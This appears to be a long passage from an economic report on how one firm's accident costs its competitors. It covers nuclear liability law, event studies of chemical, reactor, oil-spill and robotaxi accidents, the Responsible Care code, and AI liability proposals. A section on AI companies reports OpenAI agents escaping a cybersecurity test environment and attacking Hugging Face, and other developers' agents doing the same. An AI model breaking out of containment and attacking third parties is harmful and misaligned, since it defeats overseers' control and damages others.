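| $20 billion | $500 million | $158 million | about $4.5 billion |

After a $10 billion accident, a company whose only reactor caused the harm would owe $100 million in retrospective premiums, while a company with 20 reactors and a perfect record would owe $2 billion. The company at fault would also lose its reactor, but it would pay only a tiny share of the public's losses. No operator has yet had to pay a retrospective premium, because the claims after Three Mile Island stayed within the first layer.

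The Act therefore makes other firms share liability with the firm at fault. In effect, Congress added to the spillover loss that public opinion already imposed. Sharing can work in a small industry. If the five firms had to split 2,000 of public harm equally, a firm that had an accident would lose 700, and its precautions would save it 21 a year, just enough to make them worth buying. Each competitor's gain from those precautions would triple, from 6 to 18 a year.

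Among 95 firms, each firm's share would be only 21, which adds about 0.6 a year to what a firm saves by being careful. The other 94 would together gain about 59 a year if it were careful. Sharing on this scale therefore mostly gives firms a reason to watch each other, which was not enough to get American utilities to act before Three Mile Island.

In return, victims have a large fund to draw on even if the operator at fault is bankrupt. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do. They add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders, such as saboteurs, if the operators' own security was inadequate. They want AI companies to be responsible in the same way when others misuse their systems.

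### Proposals for AI

Lawmakers have disagreed about whether AI developers should face more liability or less. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That June, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers who publish technical documentation from some lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals using their tools. In September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal product liability law.

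Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can already hold a careless developer liable. A firm can't escape a negligence claim by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In a 1932 case they cite, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. This partly answers the worry that an industry could avoid liability by keeping its normal practice lax. A court might also use a voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of what a reasonable AI developer would do.

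To win such a case, a victim has to find out what the developer did, and AI laboratories reveal little about their testing. Kierans and colleagues therefore want developers to document how they manage risks. They argue that this would help responsible companies prove they had been careful and might make insurance easier for them to get. But a record of known dangers also helps the people suing, so a company with something to hide will write down as little as it can. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could enforce good practice through certification, with capped liability to encourage companies to take part.

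In 2024, Trout proposed borrowing more directly from nuclear law. Developers of frontier models would face strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from its customers or suppliers. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability. Trout's 2025 proposal for a compulsory mutual developed the insurance part of this plan.

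One objection to a cap is that it protects a developer from paying for the worst harm it could do. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above its resources and backed by insurance would leave victims better off. He also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. He may be right, but doing less of something very dangerous can also benefit the public. For disasters that no insurer could cover, he would rely on the government. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Trout answers in a separate paper, would let courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for the larger risk before such a disaster happened, while a court could still enforce payment.

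Whether compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can recognise precautions. Suppose the firm with assets of 500 has to insure against the charge of 367. An insurer that can recognise precautions would charge a careful firm 11 a year less. The firm also saves 9 a year on its uninsured losses, so precautions are just worth their cost of 20. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, and the firm saves only 9 a year by taking care, which is less than the 15 it would save with no insurance.

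In 2024 Trout expected insurers to overcome this by studying how accidents might happen and inspecting developers, as nuclear insurers do with reactors. By 2025 he was less confident that they would.

Compulsory insurance could also keep small companies out of the market. Trout replies that making everyone buy it spreads the risk and so lowers premiums, and that AI is likely to end up with very few developers anyway. The second point does not help start-ups. His scheme would also burden careful firms, since every frontier developer would have to buy insurance and admit the insurer's inspectors before it had done any harm.

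## Whether one firm's accident costs the others

A careful firm has little reason to accept compulsory insurance, outside inspectors or any other common burden unless its competitors' accidents cost it money. The five-firm example assumed that they do, and set the spillover loss at 200 million dollars per accident. To measure the actual loss, researchers have mostly studied competitors' share prices. Those prices reflect only what investors expect, so it also helps to look at what governments later stopped competitors from doing.

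### How an event study works

An event study measures how far share prices departed from their expected course after an event. The researcher begins by working out how a company's shares usually move with the stock market:

expected return = a + b × market return.

Here b, known as beta, is the percentage by which the shares usually move when the market moves by 1 percent, and a is their average return on a day when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

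Suppose a chemical company has a beta of 0.8 and an alpha of zero. In the week after an explosion at a competitor, the market rises 1 percent and the company's shares fall 0.4 percent. They should have risen 0.8 percent, so the cumulative abnormal return is −1.2 percent. If the company is worth $10 billion, investors think the explosion has cost it about $120 million.

The method suits accidents because nobody can time them to coincide with other announcements. But it misses any danger that investors had already allowed for. If a company's shares have been cheap for years because everybody expects accidents in its industry, their price may hardly move when an accident happens.

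### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 candidates and kept 92, after dropping those that injured nobody, those they could not date or trace to a firm, and those that coincided with other important company news. They then measured the cumulative abnormal returns of other firms with chemical operations over the next five days. The study covers 735 firms.

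The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average. The loss for other firms with plants in the same branch of the industry depended heavily on the period.

| Period | Share of observations | Average loss to other firms in the same branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | 4% | about 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the Responsible Care programme | 17% | about 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | 79% | negligible |

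In the years just after Bhopal, a competitor lost about as large a share of its value as firms at fault lost over the whole study. In the five-firm example, a competitor loses two thirds as much as the firm that has the accident. That assumption looks reasonable for an industry that has recently had a catastrophe, but too high for the other sixteen years of the study.

The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain. It comes from about 1,200 of the study's 30,751 observations, and each accident supplied 334 observations on average, so four accidents would be enough to account for it. The share prices recorded in the same five days aren't independent tests, because a change in the price of oil would move many of them together. The apparent increase after Bhopal therefore depends on very few accidents.

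There is much more data from after 1989, but Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, was only one of the things that had changed by then. From 1987 the government required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, which may also have made accidents less surprising to investors. Barnett and King did check whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the leak had no significant effect.

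The level of the losses is also less certain than the difference between branches of the industry. In Barnett and King's simplest estimate, after an accident that injured three or four employees and killed none, other firms in the same branch returned 0.15 percent less than expected, while chemical firms in other branches returned about 0.7 percent more. Firms in other branches may have gained business, or the method may have set every firm's expected return slightly too low. Either way, firms in the same branch did nearly 0.9 percentage points worse than those in other branches. A death cost competitors another 0.8 percent.

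These were small accidents. Only about a quarter killed an employee, and Barnett and King left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They are agnostic about whether losses of this size led the industry to create Responsible Care. They believe firms were worried about larger accidents, which their figures don't measure.

*Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) found that Bhopal also made competitors' shares more volatile. Volatility later fell for members of Responsible Care but not for other chemical firms. In the 2008 study, however, members lost as much as non-members when another firm had an accident. Both results can be true, since volatility measures the size of price movements and not their direction, but they leave it unclear whether investors thought members were safer.

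Investors do seem to have distinguished between chemical companies immediately after the Bhopal leak. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that other chemical companies' shares fell, but that companies that had told investors more about their environmental record lost less. This fits Tirole's theory, because investors could judge those companies partly on their own records.

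### Reactor accidents at home and abroad

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was large, and dozens of listed utilities had reactors of their own. Barnett and King cite a study by Hill and Schneeweis (1983) as evidence that shares in electric utilities as a whole lost value. According to Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, the same study found that only utilities with nuclear plants had statistically significant losses in the month of the accident and the month after. Other firms' losses therefore seem to have depended more on whether they used nuclear power than on whether they sold electricity.

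*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) found a similar pattern in daily share prices. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) gives the figures. Five weeks after the accident, the 83 utilities sampled had lost an average of 4 percent. Those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power had lost 6.6 percent, and those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the damaged one, had lost 6.9 percent. If investors had mainly feared a defect in that company's reactors, its customers should have lost much more than other nuclear utilities. The small difference suggests that investors expected the public and the regulator to turn against nuclear power in general, although the two groups of utilities probably overlapped.

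According to Ferstl and colleagues, a 1986 study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found that bond investors also demanded extra interest from all American electric utilities after the accident, and the most from nuclear utilities. A utility that borrows billions to build a plant would pay that extra interest for decades.

Other researchers found no spillover. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) followed 17 utilities that ran their own reactors and 28 that had no nuclear plants, for 60 weeks before and after the accident. The cumulative abnormal returns of both groups fluctuated around zero. Only those of General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, declined persistently. The published version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1986), allowed for changes in beta after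 the accident and found no abnormal returns even for the plant's owner.

That last result casts doubt on the test, because General Public Utilities had cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A method that finds nothing unusual in its shares could easily miss a 4 percent loss at other companies. The test also covers a very long period. After the accident, the nuclear group's shares typically strayed about 2 percent from their expected course in a week, which implies a typical gap of about 15 percent over 60 weeks. Bowen and colleagues' five-week period suits the question better, though it can't show whether the loss lasted.

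The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 hurt American utilities too, even though the Soviet reactor had a different design. An early study found the largest losses among utilities that got less than 20 percent of their power from nuclear plants, which is hard to explain if investors were worried about nuclear power. Aktar later studied 99 utilities and found that those with more nuclear power lost more, as did those that already had trouble with the federal regulator, the NRC. Investors may have thought that these companies were less safe, or that the regulator would act against them first. Either way, a good record gave a utility some protection, which weakens the claim that careful firms suffer as much as careless ones.

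Ferstl and colleagues found that nuclear operators' shares fell by more than expected in Japan, France and Germany after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. They could not confirm any effect in the United States. Cooper found that American reactors had many of the weaknesses that Fukushima exposed, so fear of technical faults alone would have lowered American operators' shares too. Ferstl and colleagues think investors expected a change of policy in the three countries where shares fell.

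Alternative energy companies gained from the disaster. On the first two trading days after it, a worldwide index of nuclear companies fell 7.7 and 5.4 percent, while an index of clean energy companies rose about 4.6 percent each day. An accident can therefore reduce the value of one industry and shift part of the lost value to another, as Baniak and Grajzl assume in their model. But the evidence for individual countries is limited because the French and Japanese samples each contained only one alternative energy company.

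### When competitors gain

The best-known study of product recalls, by Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), found that competitors lost too. Barnett and King report that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them. That is hard to believe, since General Motors should have gained some of the worried customers. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls, corrected errors in the sample, and found little evidence that either the recalling company or its competitors lost anything.

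Barnett and King also cite an estimate that makers of non-prescription medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982. In that case, customers had reason to distrust every company's packaging.

In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) sorted airlines by how many routes they shared with the airline that crashed. Airlines with many shared routes tended to gain, because passengers could switch to them. Airlines with few shared routes tended to lose, because they won no passengers and some people were less willing to fly. These gains and losses could offset each other, so the average across all airlines could be near zero even though the crash affected each of them.

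Executives may also misjudge the spillover. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, an Amoco executive complained that his company would "have to live with the sins of our brothers" (quoted by Barnett and King). But Patten and Nance (1998) found that other oil companies' shares generally rose after the spill, because investors expected fuel prices to rise. The executive could still have been right about the cost of new rules, because a higher oil price would have hidden it in the share prices. Lobbying depends on what managers believe, and they seem to remember being blamed better than the extra profit.

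Many businesses can switch from one AI developer's model to another's fairly easily, as travelers can switch airlines, whereas a utility that has built a reactor cannot swap it for a competitor's. If an accident made businesses distrust one AI developer, its competitors would gain. The competitors would lose only if customers gave up on AI or governments restricted the whole industry.

### American reactors after Three Mile Island

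The American government restricted other companies after Three Mile Island, but less severely than people often suppose. Walker and Wellock record that the NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident. In February 1980 it resumed allowing new plants to load fuel and run at low power, and that August, about 17 months after the accident, it issued the first new full-power licence. It licensed more than 40 other reactors over the next nine years.

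The commission approved no newly proposed plants for decades, but utilities had stopped proposing them. They ordered no reactors after 1978, the year before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island, and emphasise that the industry already had serious economic problems.

*How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* gives a more dramatic account. It blames the accident for stopping the growth of the American reactor fleet and estimates the resulting carbon dioxide emissions at 55 billion tons. It starts from a national goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which was already out of reach when utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978. Still, 60 percent of the cancellations came after the accident, which may have ended some troubled projects that utilities would otherwise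 have completed. Nobody can say how many, because utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand.

The new safety rules are a clearer case of spillover, because they applied to plants that were running well. Utilities had to train and test operators more thoroughly, and the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every site. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982) put the cost of the necessary modifications at about $50 million per plant. For the roughly 70 reactors licensed at the time, the total would have been around $3.5 billion. That is more than three times the $975 million that Chen and colleagues give as the estimated cost of cleaning up the damaged reactor.

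But many of these plants needed the changes. Walker and Wellock write that malfunctions like those at Three Mile Island had already occurred at other plants, but that nobody had collected and shared the information. So some of the $50 million bought protection that a well-informed utility would have wanted anyway.

One rule led to a much larger loss for a company that had no accident. After Three Mile Island, utilities had to prepare plans to evacuate people within ten miles of a plant, and these plans needed the help of state and local officials. New York refused to help with the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to run it commercially in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant in neighbouring New Hampshire, but the NRC changed its rules to accept a utility's own plan, and Seabrook received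 its licence in 1990. Chernobyl had meanwhile strengthened public opposition to nuclear power. In a May 1986 poll, 78 percent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany went further. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent extension of reactors' working lives, and the government then ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service. That summer parliament voted to close the remaining nine by the end of 2022, a deadline the government later extended to April 2023 for the last three.

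The companies that owned these reactors had done nothing to cause the accident, which a tsunami had set off in Japan. Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima. In *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns*, a study of German nuclear companies, Schug estimates that shareholders in three companies lost 6.94 billion euros. He finds that Merkel's announcement had a significant effect of its own, but it came on the first day that shares traded after the accident, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of the accident.

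Germany's reaction to Fukushima partly reflected its domestic politics. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident, against strong public opposition. An important state election was due on 27 March. The accident revived a recent policy, so a country where nuclear power was popular might have reacted quite differently. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about 2.4 billion euros for part of their losses, after the constitutional court found that the phase-out had treated some of them unfairly.

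Japan's restrictions were more directly related to the difference between careful and careless operators. The country had 54 reactors before the disaster. The authorities did not let the surviving ones restart after routine maintenance, and by May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer, but Japan again had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015. By then, a new regulator had written stricter standards that each reactor had to meet before it could restart.

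The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground, so it survived the tsunami and shut down safely. It also sheltered local people who had lost their homes. Yet none of its reactors restarted until late 2024, more than thirteen years after the earthquake. Tohoku Electric would have lost far less if Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant, had taken similar care.

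Japan nevertheless had a reason to stop every reactor. All of its plants are in earthquake-prone areas, and the old regulator that had approved Fukushima as safe had approved the others too. When an accident discredits the inspectors as well as the operator, other firms can't prove they are safe by showing that they met the old standard. Governors and courts added to the delays.

### Drilling in deep water

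On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 men and began a spill that lasted 87 days. At the end of May the US government banned new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. The ban stopped work on 33 exploratory wells but did not apply to existing production.

Companies that serviced the rigs sued. In June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the ban, ruling that the government had not explained why a failure on one rig made all the others dangerous. The government imposed a slightly different ban in July and lifted the new ban in October, earlier than planned. The stoppage lasted longer, because regulators issued no permit for the kind of well the ban had covered until the end of February 2011. They first wanted companies to show that they could contain a blowout on the sea floor. ExxonMobil, Chevron,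 Shell and ConocoPhillips had promised $1 billion for shared equipment to do this.

In June 2010 executives of those four companies told Congress that they would not have drilled BP's well as BP had. They were complaining, as careful firms, of suffering for a careless one, and they may well have been right about the well. But members of Congress had read the companies' plans for dealing with an oil spill and found them almost identical to BP's. Several of the plans explained how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. The following January a presidential commission concluded that the causes of the blowout were systemic and could lead to another without reform of the whole industry. The competitors were perhaps better than BP at preventing a blowout, but they were no more ready to stop one, and this became obvious only because of the stoppage.

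### Cruise and the regulator that singled out one company

Regulators sometimes restrict only the firm that had the accident. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It said the vehicles were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Officials complained that the company had initially not told them about the dragging.

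Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permits and continued carrying passengers. In March 2024 another state regulator let it expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. Waymo suffered no spillover loss and no longer had a large competitor in the city.

Arizona had acted in much the same way in 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian and the governor suspended only Uber. Toyota and Nvidia voluntarily paused their own road tests for a while.

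California could act against Cruise alone because each operator held its own permit and had to report its own crashes. The regulator had separate records to compare, and part of its complaint concerned Cruise's honesty, which had no bearing on Waymo. This supports the view that only the firm at fault should suffer for an accident, but Waymo could not have escaped blame unless common licensing rules already covered both companies. The case may also be a poor guide to catastrophes. The robotaxi injured one person, and a crash that killed a busload of children might have ended driverless cars in California for every company.

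### AI companies since July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks when they got out of their test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had very likely carried it out. It was the most prominent AI accident so far in which one company's system damaged another company, and people soon asked what governments would do to the rest of the industry.

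Some officials focused on OpenAI. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the attack, Axios reported. Other responses covered several companies. President Trump signed an accord on safety auditors with six of them that month, and three bills were before Congress by December.

None of this is an industry-wide restriction like those on German reactors or deepwater wells. The accord carries no legal penalty, and a bill costs a developer only lobbyists' fees until it passes. If a company hired an external auditor only because of OpenAI's accident, the auditor's fee would be a spillover loss, but a small one compared with the revenue of the companies that signed the accord.

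Even that small loss would be hard to attribute to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their own agents, so an official who wants auditors at Anthropic can cite Anthropic's record. The accidents suggest that developers shared a weakness in how they contained their tests, much as the oil companies had shared a bad plan for spills.

The timing also makes it hard to tell whether regulators' scrutiny of other firms was a spillover from the attack. On 30 September, two months after the attack, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. California's law on frontier AI had also been in force since January. Officials were already moving towards regulating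 these companies, and the attack may only have sped them up.

Share prices haven't settled the question either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so any effect on their AI business would be hard to find in their share prices. Anthropic listed its shares in November. If another developer now has a serious accident and Anthropic doesn't, researchers will be able to see from Anthropic's share price within a week whether investors think it has lost or gained business.

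## Whether voluntary codes hold without penalties

After Bhopal, chemical companies' shares fell when a competitor had an accident. The industry responded with a voluntary code, Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) launched in October 1989. Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not cover many firms in its industry, so economists have been able to compare pollution and accidents at thousands of plants inside and outside the programme.

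The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole.

### What members promised

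Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the use of products after sale.

Members had to set up programmes and appoint specialists, but they chose their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

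Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one.

A voluntary code without penalties could still change how firms behave. Executives who meet regularly may embarrass colleagues whose plants are dirty, adopt each other's standards, or learn cheaper ways to prevent leaks. But the code could also attract firms with poor records, because they gain most from looking respectable. Once they have joined, they may make less effort on safety because campaigners leave them alone. If sued, they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice.

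### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories have had to report since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

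King and Lenox added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its total was above or below their estimate for a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry, so a large plant did not look badly run merely because of its size.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made little besides chemicals had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, and they were the most likely to join. However, firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to join.

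From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so members lagged behind a general improvement. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to the firms outside it.

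The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

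Another difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If a company joined because it was struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, it would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticised the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because plants reported changes in output inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

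They dealt with the first problem by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, and this persuades the company to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If many such plants become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, membership is probably the cause.

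The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The method would be biased if a firm such as Dow used what it learned at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana, but that bias would make members look better than they were, so it can't explain the result.

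### Whether members had fewer accidents

Pollution is an imperfect test because accidents damaged the industry's reputation more than routine emissions did. The programme looks much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. This is very close to the fall from 4 to 1 percent in the five-firm example, and the programme achieved it without fines or outside inspectors.

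The size of the effect is uncertain. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, perhaps 15 percent. The study's main method showed a larger reduction in accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the codes (5.75 per 100 plants) than in accidents of all kinds. Unless the samples differ or other accidents became more common, the estimates must be rather imprecise. Even a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, though, implies savings of $180 million a year.

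Members may have prevented accidents but not pollution because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while a steady release of fumes costs it little. A code that spreads cheap ways of preventing explosions can therefore work well without penalties. It can do much less when precautions cost a firm more than they save.

### Calming the public without making plants safer

Barnett and King found that the programme reduced spillover losses from accidents at member firms. After it began, such an accident lowered other companies' share prices by about one percentage point less than before. After allowing for this, they found no significant evidence that the programme had reduced the damage from accidents at non-member firms. Members got no extra protection themselves, so joining mainly protected a firm's competitors.

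They think openness may be the reason. Responsible Care obliged companies to tell the people around a plant about its dangers, and members gave thousands of plant tours. A city manager who had visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he didn't expect all scepticism to disappear. Large firms also helped small ones respond to accidents. If neighbours already know roughly how likely a leak is, they learn little from a leak when it happens and have less reason to turn against the industry's other plants.

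Barnett and King did not measure how much each company disclosed, so other explanations remain possible. The association also spent millions of dollars on advertising to make the industry seem more human, and a trade association can lobby officials more effectively than its members can separately. Either activity could have limited the damage after an accident.

King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by changing what people think, whereas fishermen cannot restore a depleted fishery that way. If the public had overestimated the danger of chemical plants, honest information benefited everyone, but if it had not, the programme may have relieved firms of pressure that would have made them safer.

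The finding makes it harder to explain why firms joined. If competitors benefited whether or not they were members, every firm should have waited for the others to join. One possible answer is that chemical companies are each other's best customers, so a large firm can insist that its suppliers take part. Barnett and King mention this but say the evidence is a few anecdotes.

### What outside auditors changed

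The association moved slowly towards outside checks. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe a voluntary peer review that began in 1996. The reviewers assessed whether a company had suitable management systems but did not check its emissions or whether it obeyed the law.

By 2002, legislation covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988, so a company that promised to carry them out was mostly promising to obey the law. That year the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, said it was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King recalls in his Tuck School of Business article that the association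 resisted at first, but then changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining members.

Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would let the programme achieve its promise, but later research found little sign that they did. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no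 statistically significant effect on accidents.

Li and colleagues could have missed a moderate improvement because serious accidents are rare. Their result also doesn't contradict Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who measured the effect of membership before certification began. The code may have prevented accidents in the 1990s by spreading good methods, leaving little for auditors to improve.

The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but they don't set a limit on emissions or accidents. A badly run firm can buy such a system and keep its paperwork in order. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members over the same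 period, we can't tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

### Why trade associations rarely punish

A voluntary code can't impose a penalty larger than the value of membership. In the five-firm example, an effective penalty has to exceed 11 million dollars a year. But if the association's advice, lobbying and good name are worth 5 million a year to a firm, it will leave rather than pay a larger fine. This was a particular problem for Responsible Care because much of its benefit also went to firms that never joined.

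An association has its own reasons to be lenient, because it depends on members' fees and each company that leaves weakens its claim to represent the industry. Lenox adds that trade associations mainly lobby to reduce the cost of regulation, which is very different from imposing costs on the members who fund that lobbying. Expelling a dangerous company may even make matters worse, because the company would keep running its plants without other members' advice.

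Competition law restricts what the remaining members can do to such a firm. It generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. It also generally forbids them to jointly refuse to deal with someone, since a cartel could use a boycott to punish a company for charging less. A good motive doesn't necessarily make a boycott legal. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs, ran its own tribunals, and fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, saying the boycott would have been unjustified even if copying had been illegal in every state.

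Courts also have good reason to be suspicious of safety standards. In the early 1970s, an executive at a leading maker of boiler controls sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose safety code many states had adopted. He helped arrange a committee letter that cast doubt on a small competitor's device, and his company's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An association that calls a member's competitor unsafe therefore risks an expensive lawsuit, even when the criticism is fair.

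American courts often let associations set standards and expel members. They are more tolerant when expulsion does little harm to a firm's ability to compete, but the threat of such an expulsion is also less likely to deter firms from breaking the standards.

Private bodies can overcome these limits if someone outside the industry punishes careless firms. King and Lenox think the outsiders must be independent enough to be fair and well enough informed to know which firms are careless. For INPO, the outsider was the nuclear regulator. INPO twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. The press and campaign groups can also put pressure on firms, but only if they have the information. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because the law required its plants to report what they released.

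### AI companies' promises

AI developers have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes advice on safety practice and helps its members share information, but it cannot stop any of them from releasing a model. If its members agreed to stop training new models until they had better safeguards, they would be restricting output together. Competition authorities might object, which is why Dario Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver.

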